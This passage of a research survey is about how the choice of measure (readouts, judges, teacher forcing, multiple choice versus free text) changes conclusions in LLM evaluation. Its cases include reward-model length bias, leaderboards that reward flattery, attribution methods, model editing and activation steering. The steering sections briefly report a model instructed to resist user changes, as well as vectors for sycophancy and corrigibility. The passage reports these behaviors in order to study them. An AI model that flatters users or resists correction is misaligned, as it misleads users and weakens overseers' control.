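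Removing one bias can thus create another. Reber and colleagues found a hint of this in a reward model that its developers had designed to be less sensitive to length. Its sensitivity to length had fallen less than the naive method suggested, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

If an experiment shows that a driver raises the reward and also makes responses longer, the double-rewrite estimates show roughly how much of the increase in reward the extra length could explain.

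### Preferences beyond length

If raters cared only about length, a preference score would measure only length. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence with Applications to Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested whether one judge, an early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, judged only by length, using 3,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena.

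They first predicted the judge's choice from the lengths of the prompt and both responses and from which models wrote the responses. The *residual* is the actual choice (1 for response A, 0 for response B) minus the predicted probability of A. They then used embeddings to find response pairs that were similar to other response pairs, and multiplied the residuals of these neighboring pairs together.

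Suppose the predicted probability that the judge chooses A is 0.6 for each of two neighboring pairs. If the judge chooses A in both, each residual is 0.4 and the product is +0.16. If it chooses A in one and B in the other, the product is 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24. When the embeddings contain no further information about the choice, these products average zero. A clearly positive total means the judge treats similar pairs alike in a way that length and model identity don't explain.

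The test found such a pattern (p = 0.0008). A version that used only half the data for the comparison also found it (p = 0.0256), but two rival methods did not (p-values of about 0.2). The new test also found a pattern in human quality ratings of 3,400 other responses, after adjustment for length and the number of annotations (p = 0.0020).

So length and model identity don't fully explain this judge's preferences, but the test doesn't show what else affects them or how strongly. The remaining pattern may reflect the responses' style rather than their substance, because embeddings capture both and the adjustment didn't account for headings, lists or tone.

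### Preference as the right target

Some researchers see less of a problem here because an assistant exists to serve its users, so they consider clear layout and a pleasant tone part of a good answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang write that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", although they also want to measure content and style separately. Scale AI collects its comparisons during ordinary chats and encourages users to continue with the model they chose, which gives users a reason to choose carefully.

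Critics argued that companies could inflate their scores on Arena's leaderboard by testing many versions of a model privately and releasing the best. Arena replied that such selection adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, that the advantage disappears as new users vote, and that any larger gain has to come from a substantially better model. This answers the objection about selection, but new votes can't correct the scores for the voters' shared taste for flattery.

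Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* addresses that objection with about 50,000 votes from the British and American public, though Prolific sells access to human raters and so has an interest in the result. The more effective answer won without help from length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Longer responses won slightly less often than shorter ones, unlike in the earlier collections.

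Flattery improved a response's odds of winning. After Prolific accounted for each model's overall strength, an increase of one standard deviation in a response's flattery, relative to its rival, multiplied its odds by 1.12, enough to turn an even contest into a 53% chance of winning. The corresponding factor for achieving the user's goal was 1.28. Before the adjustment, the factor for flattery was 1.33, but some of that effect arose because certain models were both more flattering and different in overall strength. Language models scored both properties, so these figures also depend on those models' judgments.

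A stronger objection is that people may prefer advice that doesn't help them. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI advice for evaluating information. The style participants liked most did not significantly improve their accuracy, and the style that improved it most ranked third in preference. The researchers could detect this mismatch because the tasks had correct answers. When advice is open-ended, a preference score alone would not reveal a similar mismatch.

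The choice of rater can reverse the sign of an effect. The quality scores in the job-advice example could come from an outsider who thinks that quitting is usually unwise. A user who already wants to quit might give blunt encouragement 0.6, courteous encouragement 0.9 and discouragement 0.3. With these scores, adding the user's opinion to the prompt raises the average quality from 0.51 to 0.63, an effect of +0.12. The outsider's scores gave an effect of −0.11 for the same responses.

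## Which parts of a prompt matter under different measures

The job-advice example showed that readouts can rank the same drivers differently, but its numbers were invented. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared six readouts on real articles and questions. Its method, MExGen, scores each part of a source text by how much the model's response depends on it. This is the most direct comparison available because only the readout changed, while the model and the texts stayed the same.

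### Six readouts and three algorithms

MExGen deletes parts of the text and measures how far the result departs from the model's original response. The readouts measure this departure in different ways.

| Readout | What it measures after a deletion | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Average log-probability per token of the original response | The model under study |
| Embedding similarity | Cosine similarity between the new and original responses | A small embedding model |
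| BERTScore | Similarity between the tokens of the two responses | DeBERTa |
| Entailment | Log-odds that each response follows from the other | DeBERTa |
| BARTScore | Probability of the original response for a summarizer that reads the new one | DistilBART |
| SUMM | Nearly the same as BARTScore, adapted from the SHAP software library | DistilBART |

Only the log-probability readout uses rescoring. For the other five, the model writes a new response to each shortened text at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next token. This avoids sampling noise, but as described earlier, a deletion can lower the log-probability without changing the response, and the five text-based readouts then show no effect.

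Each readout works with any of three algorithms. Leave-one-out deletes one part at a time. C-LIME deletes small random combinations of parts, at most three at once, and fits a linear model to the results, much as ContextCite does. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values but considers only deletions among a part's near neighbors. For all three, the number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of parts. To limit the calls, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words.

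Monteiro Paes and colleagues used news articles from two summarization datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They tested four main models. DistilBART, a summarizer (306 million parameters), and Flan-T5-Large (770 million) supplied probabilities. The larger Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B returned only text, so the comparison between log-probability and the other readouts comes from the two smaller models.

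### How closely the rankings agree

For each article or question, Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the scores from each pair of readouts, then averaged the correlations over the dataset.

| Task | Algorithm | Between text-based readouts | Between log-probability and text-based readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (XSUM, DistilBART) | C-LIME | 0.68–0.95 | 0.43–0.58 |
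| Summaries (XSUM, DistilBART) | L-SHAP | 0.63–0.93 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Questions (SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large) | C-LIME | 0.70–0.90 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Questions (SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large) | L-SHAP | 0.77–0.89 | 0.44–0.47 |

The text-based readouts agreed with one another much better than any of them agreed with log-probability. Some of that agreement comes from shared parts. BARTScore and SUMM, whose correlation was 0.95, use the same scoring model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose this setup to test whether the two readouts were nearly equivalent, and found that they were. BERTScore and entailment also share a model. All five text-based readouts compare regenerated text, so a deletion that happens to make the model write a different summary affects all of them at once. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measures would be.

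Rank correlation can also exaggerate a disagreement, because it gives unimportant parts as much weight as important ones. Suppose one readout gives five sentences the scores 10, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The same sentence scores far above the rest in both readouts, yet the rank correlation is 0. The cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest scores, is 0.999.

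Something like this seems to have happened with the questions. Under C-LIME, log-probability had rank correlations of only 0.37 to 0.39 with the other readouts, but cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.86. An answer about a short passage often depends on a few words, and how the remaining words rank may be close to arbitrary. For the summaries, the cosine similarities were lower, at 0.58 to 0.72, so the readouts probably differed on important parts too.

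IBM's *MExGen for Summarization*, a worked example from the same project, shows the disagreement within one article. DistilBART's summary of a news story about the clothing company Inditex reported a sharp rise in profits "helped by a surge in sales". The table gives L-SHAP scores for four of the article's 17 sentences, each divided by the highest score under the same readout.

| What the sentence reports | Entailment | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | SUMM | BARTScore |
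|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net earnings rose 8% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sales rose 11% | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Online stores opened in 11 more countries | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| An analyst expects the firm to need fewer new stores | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The top-ranked sentence for the same summary depends on the measure. BERTScore, SUMM and BARTScore rank the earnings sentence first. Embedding similarity ranks the sentence about online stores first, and entailment ranks the analyst's prediction first, although the summary mentions neither the stores nor the prediction. The sentence about sales, which the summary clearly reflects, ranks second under embedding similarity, fifth under entailment and BERTScore, and eighth under SUMM and BARTScore.

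### Testing scores with the readout that produced them

Researchers commonly compare the accuracy of different scores by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the prompt and measuring how much the response changes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the parts by score per token and deleted them in that order until a fifth of the text was gone. They plotted the change in the response as they deleted more text and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means that the highest-ranked parts had more influence on the response.

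However, measuring the change also requires a readout, and the test is partly circular if the same readout produced the scores. With leave-one-out scores and parts of equal length, the test first deletes the part with the highest score, and the change it records is exactly that score. No other ranking can do better at this step, whatever the readout measures. Even a readout that counted commas would do well, because the test would first delete the sentence with the greatest effect on the number of commas.

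The later steps are more informative because they delete several parts together, which tests whether the separate scores predict the joint effect. A test that uses the same readout as the scores can therefore compare algorithms, but, like ContextCite's tests, it can't show that the readout is the right one.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues cross-evaluated the six readouts by using each to score the parts of 1,000 XSUM articles, then testing every set of scores with log-probability, BERTScore and SUMM. Scores generally did best when the test used the readout that had produced them. Log-probability scores generalized best across the tests, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend them when a model's probabilities are available. When the test used log-probability, BERTScore came closest to matching them, followed closely by embedding similarity. The results were similar with L-SHAP and for Flan-T5-Large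 on questions.

Success on a test is stronger evidence when the test uses a different readout from the one used to compute the scores. In two of the experiments, PartitionSHAP, an older method that divides a text into spans, computed its scores from log-probabilities. Deleting the parts found by C-LIME with BERTScore, which uses only text, still lowered the log-probability more. PartitionSHAP had at least as many model calls, so a lack of calls doesn't explain its weaker result. IBM's worked example also computes scores from text and tests them with log-probability.

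The choice among the three algorithms made less difference. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the areas for leave-one-out, C-LIME and L-SHAP were within about 11% of one another. These tests used matching readouts, which is acceptable here because all three algorithms benefited equally.

The comparison with models' own explanations was less even. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked two models to rank the parts of an article by their importance for the summary each had just written. They compared these rankings with C-LIME's, using the same readout to compute C-LIME's scores and to run the test.

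| Model and dataset | Readout | Area for C-LIME | Area for the model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B, XSUM | Log-probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, XSUM | BARTScore | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | Log-probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | BARTScore | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 |

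C-LIME beat the models' own rankings every time, but only C-LIME had scored the parts with the same readout as the test. The size of its advantage also depended on the readout. On XSUM, the area for Granite's own ranking was half of C-LIME's when the readout was log-probability and 81% of it when the readout was BARTScore. For DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, the gap on CNN/Daily Mail was small enough that a third readout could plausibly reverse it.

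### What practitioners found convincing

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to compare explanations. Each participant saw a news article and DistilBART's summary of it, along with two colorings of the article that showed how important each part was, one based on BERTScore and the other on log-probability. When asked which coloring better explained how the model had produced the summary, participants chose the BERTScore one 57% of the time and the log-probability one 35% of the time, and called the two identical in the remaining cases. When asked which they preferred, they chose BERTScore 64% of the time and log-probability 31%.

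This result is compatible with the cross-evaluation because the two tests measured different things. The deletion tests measured how well the scores predict what happens when someone removes part of the article. The participants could only judge whether the highlighted passages looked like a plausible basis for the summary. Highlighting a sentence that affects the model's choice of words for no obvious reason would lower an explanation's rating, even if the explanation were right. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured perceived faithfulness.

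The 57% result is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 50% to 65%, about the width expected from 176 independent answers. But each of the 88 participants answered twice about the same article, once with C-LIME colorings and once with L-SHAP colorings, and the study used only ten articles. Accounting for this would widen the interval, so the preference result is more secure than the faithfulness result.

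Participants also rated C-LIME as more faithful than L-SHAP (p = 0.011), although the two scored nearly the same on the deletion tests. Readers can therefore find one explanation more credible than another for reasons that have little to do with how well each predicts the model's behavior.

It is unclear how far these findings extend to advice or conversation. A summary should follow its article, so deleting an important sentence often removes recognizable content from the response, which most readouts can detect. In a conversation, a user's stated opinion or polite greeting may change the recommendation or tone without supplying any content. Readouts that give similar results for missing facts may give different results for changes in tone. Larger models could also behave differently, for example by filling in a deleted fact from memory.

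### Entailment as the standard

To address the circularity problem, Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the "gold standard". They argue that testing with token probabilities unfairly favors methods that use those probabilities to compute their scores. They also report results for embedding similarity and log-probability, so readers can see how much the choice of measure matters.

In their main test, the prompt is a list of facts about a person, and the model writes a biography using only those facts. An attribution method selects the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The researchers then run the model twice, once with only the selected facts and once with only the others, and measure how well each new biography preserves the target sentence. For log-probability, they instead rescore the original sentence under each reduced prompt. The result is the difference between the two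 scores:

$$\text{gap} = \text{retention with only the selected facts} - \text{retention without them}$$

The table gives the gaps for biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B. ESCI, the researchers' own method, uses a trained substitute model. String matching selects facts whose wording resembles the target sentence.

| Method | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
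| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using only text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI beats string matching only under entailment. Under log-probability, string matching has the largest gap by far. The circularity objection doesn't explain this, because string matching never uses the model's probabilities. Rezaee and colleagues attribute its advantage to copied wording, but they also describe string matching as a "quasi-ground truth" for this dataset. In a biography written only from supplied facts, a copied name or date is good evidence of where the sentence came from.

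How well a model appears to explain itself depends even more on the measure. For biographies by Gemma-2-9B, the model's own selection of facts had the largest entailment gap of the eight text-only methods, at 0.289, compared with 0.228 for ESCI. Under embedding similarity, its gap was −0.065, which means the facts it selected preserved the sentence less well than the facts it left out.

Entailment has a weakness of its own in this test. Entailment models normally have three options, and Rezaee and colleagues drop the neutral one:

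$$\text{retention} = \frac{p(\text{entails})}{p(\text{entails}) + p(\text{contradicts})}$$

When a biography leaves out the target fact, neutral is the correct answer. Suppose the entailment model gives probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. The formula gives 0.5, as if half the fact had survived. Deleting a fact will often cause an omission rather than a contradiction, so dropping the neutral option could blur the difference between good and bad selections. Keeping that option would avoid the problem, and comparing a sample of scores with human judgments would show how much the problem matters.

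### Agreement on averages, disagreement on responses

A driver can also be an entire system prompt. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, developed a way to make models' writing more original by switching between system prompts that produce different behavior. To find such prompts, they used an approximate divergence based on the token probabilities of short responses. They checked it on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, by comparing all 1,225 pairs of 50 system prompts. Its rank correlation with average embedding distance ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 across four sets of new tasks. As with the parts of an article, the two kinds of measure agreed moderately but were not interchangeable.

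Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring novelty. They collected 58,090 responses across 60 conditions, which combined three models, five generation methods and four sets of tasks. The tasks included open-ended questions, stories, poems and unusual solutions to math problems. They defined novelty as a response's distance from ten ordinary responses by the same model to the same prompt. A judge model rated this distance from 1 to 5, an embedding score measured the distance to the closest of the ten, and a word-sequence score measured how much of the text shared no word sequence with any of them.

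| Scores compared | Averages of the 60 conditions | All individual responses | Ten responses to one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embedding | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Judge and word sequences | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Embedding and word sequences | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The judge and the embedding score ranked the conditions almost identically, but they often differed on which of ten responses to one prompt was the most novel. To see how both can be true, suppose two methods each produce two responses.

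| Response | Judge's rating | Embedding score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, first | 1 | 2 |
| Method A, second | 2 | 1 |
| Method B, first | 4 | 5 |
| Method B, second | 5 | 4 |

Both scores average 1.5 for method A and 4.5 for method B, but within each method they rank the two responses in opposite orders. The rank correlation across all four responses is still 0.6, because the difference between the methods outweighs the reversals within them.

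A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the variation in both scores comes from a component they have in common, which is the same for all responses to one prompt by one method. The rest varies between those responses, with a correlation of $r$ between the two scores. Then

$$\text{correlation over single responses} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,r$$

$$\text{correlation over averages of } n \text{ responses} = \frac{\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,r/n}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)/n}$$

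With $r = 0.38$ and $\lambda = 2/3$, the correlation over single responses is 0.79, the value Chen and colleagues observed. For averages of ten responses it is 0.97, because averaging shrinks the variation between responses and leaves the common component unchanged. These formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, but the observed correlation of 0.91 for averages of almost a thousand responses suggests that the two scores also differ slightly on the conditions themselves.

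Part of the high agreement comes from the study's design. In 12 of the 60 conditions, the model generated its responses in the ordinary way, and these responses also served as the reference for novelty, so they score close to the minimum under any measure. Without them, the correlation over individual responses falls from 0.79 to 0.70. The 0.91 figure includes them, so agreement on the other four methods may be lower.

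Agreement doesn't always fall this sharply within a prompt. Chen and colleagues also scored the diversity of each set of ten responses, and the correlation between judge and embedding scores was 0.55 over all sets and 0.57 among sets for the same prompt. Sets for the same prompt come from five generation methods, so they still differ by method. The within-prompt comparison for novelty holds the method fixed and leaves only the differences between individual responses.

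Noise may explain some of the disagreement over individual responses. Chen and colleagues argue that it can't explain the disagreement between measures, because each measure gave nearly the same ranking of conditions on two random halves of the prompts. But this check used averages, in which random errors mostly cancel, so it doesn't show how reliable a single rating is. The judge rated each response only once, at temperature 1. On a subset of the responses, different judge models preferred opposite responses in only 1.5% to 6.1% of novelty comparisons, so random error is probably not the whole explanation. However, ties were common and don't count as opposite preferences. Rating the same responses several times would show how much of the gap between 0.91 and 0.38 comes from noise and how much from a difference in what the two scores measure.

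## Whether an intervention worked under different measures

In MExGen, the sentences that mattered most varied with the readout. The choice of readout can also determine whether a change to a prompt or model appears to have any effect.

Measures may disagree about whether an intervention worked for three reasons. One readout may be inaccurate, like the judge that missed courteous encouragement. Both may be accurate but measure different properties, as when a polite greeting changes the bluntness of job advice but not the recommendation. Or the experiments may have given the model different tasks, such as answering "yes" or "no" in one and writing a page of advice in the other.

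An analyst can rule out a difference in task by applying both readouts to the same stored responses. If the results still differ, comparing each readout with careful human labels for a sample will show whether it measures its intended property correctly. If each readout matches the labels for its own property, the two measure different things.

### Prompt wording and accuracy

Many researchers have reported that a model's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the prompt's instructions. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scoring was responsible for these results. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, for example, one template labeled the options with letters and another with numbers, and some told the model to reply in a set form such as "Your choice: [option]".

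The older way to score a multiple-choice question is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, without having it write an answer. Hua and colleagues compared this with letting the model write an answer and having a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check it against the correct one. They tested Gemma-2 with 12 templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. With the older scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.90 down to 0.25, which is what guessing among four options would give, and the standard deviation across templates was 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

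Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and computed the average rank correlation between templates. The table gives the figures for the same models under both kinds of scoring.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Older scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
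| NarrativeQA | 1 open and 3 commercial models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 models | 0.96 | 0.96 |

They also report a judge figure of 0.90 for GPQA, but it covers all seven models. The ranking of the four open models still changed a good deal from template to template.

Most of this disagreement comes from errors in the older scoring. A template can change how a model phrases its answer, and a rigid rule then marks some correct answers wrong. If this happens more often with some templates than others, the error looks like an effect of the template. In NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories, the older rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". The rule for MATH counts equivalent mathematical expressions as matches, and the two methods gave nearly the same results there.

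Human labels support this reading. Three annotators checked 600 answers per benchmark, and their majority verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the judge's on the multiple-choice sets, but less well on NarrativeQA (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The error also appears with an older model, Llama-2-7B, for which using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02.

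However, all of these tasks have correct answers, and the judge's instructions were to ignore any explanation and check only the final answer. It would therefore find that wording matters little even if the templates had changed the length, tone or reasoning of the responses. That instruction is reasonable when only correctness matters, but for advice it would hide changes that a reader might care about.

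Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change, as happened with meaningless filler text. In the human-checked sample for Gemma-2, 86% of ARC-Challenge questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, compared with only 52% of GPQA questions. An answer has many chances to change across 12 templates, so these figures exaggerate the effect of any single rewording. The annotators' labels imply that two GPQA templates gave different results on at most about one question in six, on average. The model ran at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain those differences.

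Scoring can still distort results for newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For eight of the models, scores depended on whether the benchmark used answer probabilities or generated text. The median gap was 2.8 percentage points and the largest was 40.9. One benchmark also cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while reasoning, before answering, so there was no answer to score. Removing this and related restrictions raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points.

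### Edited facts

In Hua and colleagues' tests, answer probabilities made models look less reliable than they were. In research on *model editing*, which changes a model's weights to replace a particular fact, a similar measure made interventions look far more successful than they were.

The usual test of an edit is *teacher forcing*. The evaluator feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks at each step whether the model would have predicted the next token. Suppose an edit is supposed to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola", a name with four tokens, when asked whom Grete Stern married. If the edited model would have begun with "Man", its own answer would be wrong. But the evaluator replaces "Man" with the correct first token before checking the second. If the model then predicts the rest of the name, it scores 75% for getting three of the four tokens right.

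Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this test, which uses teacher forcing, with one in which the edited model writes its own answer and a judge model checks it. They used six editing methods, three models and three datasets. Average success was about 96% on every dataset with teacher forcing, but 39%, 44% and 56% on the three datasets when the models wrote their own answers.

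Both tests can be accurate because they measure different properties. Teacher forcing shows whether the model can continue a correct answer that someone else has started, while the judge's score shows whether the model gives a correct answer itself. Calling the teacher-forcing result a success rate is a mistake because the earlier tokens reveal much of the answer, as they do when scoring a late token in a fixed response.

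The results for GRACE, one of the editing methods, show that researchers also need to define "a correct answer". With Llama-2-7B on one dataset, its success rate fell from 98% to 1%. Yang and colleagues found that the rate fell mainly because the model gave the right answer and then added false information. Many of these responses would have counted as successes if they only had to contain the right answer.

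Part of the gap arose because the new test put instructions before the question. To isolate this effect, Yang and colleagues added the instructions in a test on Llama-3-8B but kept teacher forcing and the rest of the old scoring. GRACE's score fell from 1.00 to 0.41, while the other four methods' scores fell by only 5.5 to 7 points. The instructions therefore explain much of the gap for GRACE but little of it for most methods.

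### Steering vectors

*Activation steering* leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activations while it generates text. In the version called *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), a researcher collects pairs of texts that differ in one behavior, such as agreeing with the user or disagreeing. Let $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be the model's activations at a chosen layer for the two texts in pair $i$. The steering vector is the average difference over $N$ pairs:

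$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i^+ - h_i^-)$$

During generation, the researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at that layer. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behavior and a negative one should weaken it.

The easiest way to test the vector is to ask multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the behavior, and measure the probability the model gives to that option's letter. But as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out, in real use the effect has to last through a whole response, not just one answer token.

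#### The 2024 demonstration

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that whether an intervention appears to work can depend on the question's format. They instructed Llama 2 7B Chat, a small, now old model, never to let users change it. Then they applied a vector for corrigibility, meaning acceptance of such changes, and asked the model to authorize a more formal tone. The model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when the question came with two options, but when they removed the options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

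The vector was the same, but the task differed because the first version of the question supplied the words of consent. This example is weak evidence because it consists of one randomly sampled response per format, so the contrast could be due to chance.

Their second example shows how misleading a single response can be. They applied a vector for myopia, meaning a preference for immediate rewards, and asked the model whether it would like a new car now or a better one in a year. The next-token probabilities after the words "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the" suggest that the steering worked, even though the model continued with "latter option".

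| Next token | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| latter | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| immediate | Not in the top ten | 0.39 |
| shorter | Not in the top ten | 0.10 |
| short | Not in the top ten | 0.06 |
| option | 0.39 | 0.03 |

"Latter" and "immediate" were almost tied, and the three myopic words had a combined probability of 0.55. The apparent failure was therefore a measurement error caused by using one response. Pres and colleagues conclude that a test of steering should take the model's probabilities into account. Generating a hundred responses would also have revealed the effect, since about 55 of them would have begun with a myopic word.

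Pres and colleagues then tested six interventions by rescoring. For each of 50 open-ended prompts per dataset, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matched the target behavior and one that opposed it. The researchers measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. The table covers the quarter of the continuations for which the unsteered model's preference for the target behavior was weakest. The likelihoods are rescaled, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to one another. The first row shows *inference-time intervention* (ITI), a related method that changes only selected components of the model.

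| Intervention | Rise in matching continuations | Fall in opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ITI for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA for corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA for myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| CAA for hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA for sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Adding the two columns gives the change in the gap between matching and opposing continuations. This change is 0.16 for ITI but only 0.03 for corrigibility and for myopia. The myopia vector made both kinds of continuation less likely. It would have ranked second if judged only by its effect on opposing continuations. Pres and colleagues concluded that some interventions work less well than earlier reports suggested.

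They acknowledge that their measure doesn't use the full next-token distribution and that Llama 2 might never write anything like GPT-4's continuations. They consider the second problem less serious because they compare the same texts before and after steering. But like any rescoring, the test doesn't show what the steered model would write, so it doesn't fully meet their own demand for open-ended testing.

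#### Refusal and sycophancy in free text

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested three published CAA vectors in two Llama 2 models, using generated text as well as multiple-choice questions. Three judge models scored 918 responses. On 180 of these, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores.

| Behavior | Multiple choice | Effect in free text (95% interval) |
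|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Increase | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | Large increase | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | No increase (−0.48) | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

On multiple choice, the refusal vector appeared to work and the sycophancy vector didn't. The free-text results were the opposite for both. Some of the disagreement may come from steering strength, which differed between tests because Gao and colleagues followed each test's own protocol.

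Another possible cause is that a vector may push toward an answer's letter instead of its meaning. To test this, Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that pushes toward "expected" should favor whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that pushes toward the letter C should still favor C.

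With the original letters, steering raised the log-probability of the target option relative to its alternative by 4.63, averaged over four models. When the letters were reassigned in five other ways, the original letter still gained 3.00 to 4.13, while the option with the target meaning changed by between −0.97 and +2.18. The multiple-choice score therefore partly reflected a preference for a letter rather than a judgment about norms. On another dataset of moral judgments, however, the average effect followed the meaning more than the letter under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues ran these tests on other vectors, so the results don't establish why the refusal vector failed in free text.

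#### Raj's steering frontiers

Researchers still don't agree on a standard test for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes multiple choice as the usual method, while *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) calls free text scored by a judge the standard setting. Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) used both.

Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors. For each steering vector, Raj used two-option questions to choose the layer, then chose the strength that had the largest effect without lowering the model's scores on three general benchmarks by more than a set limit. Steering worked almost equally well on new questions, raising the probability of the intended option by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection.

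Raj then kept the settings chosen under a limit of three percentage points fixed and tested three behaviors in free text. Each model answered 24 prompts per behavior with negative steering, no steering and positive steering. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the responses from 0 to 4 for the target behavior, with the model and condition hidden.

| Behavior | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
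|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended under both positive and negative steering. Negative steering reduced refusals, but positive steering didn't increase them. Hallucination rose slightly under both, perhaps because pushing the activations in any direction makes the answers a little less accurate.

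Raj also tested the hallucination vectors on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a separate dataset about common misconceptions. In seven of eight combinations of model and direction, the answers moved the intended way, with intervals that excluded zero. The vectors worked on new questions with options but not in free text, so the failure in free text was most likely due to the different task rather than the new questions. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) similarly found that steering carries over to a new task only if the trait fits naturally there.

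Measurement error is also possible, because Raj did not compare the judge's scores with human ones. For example, the judge could have missed some polite refusals, which would hide an increase. Measurement error seems less likely for refusal, since Gao and colleagues also found no increase, using judges that agreed closely with people. Both studies found that sycophancy vectors work in free text. Their results differ on hallucination, which rose clearly under Gao and colleagues' positive steering, but the two studies used different models, steering strengths and scoring rules.

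Raj's judge scores also leave out one large effect of steering. Some responses did not end within the 4,096-token limit, and Raj excluded those prompts for that model. All the failures came from Llama 3.1, on seven of 24 prompts with negative refusal steering and five of 24 with positive hallucination steering. Excluding these prompts keeps the comparison between conditions fair, but the scores then apply only to prompts on which the model finished under all three conditions. Someone deciding whether to use the vector would need the failure rate too.

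### Ratings and written answers

Many studies of models' values ask for a rating because it needs no judge. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with written answers. Its scenarios describe a government restricting a right, for example by making hurricane survivors in shelters wear tracking wristbands. Under one prompt, models judged whether the action was acceptable by giving only a number from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Under the other, they answered with a paragraph of reasoning, which GPT-4.1 then placed on the same scale.

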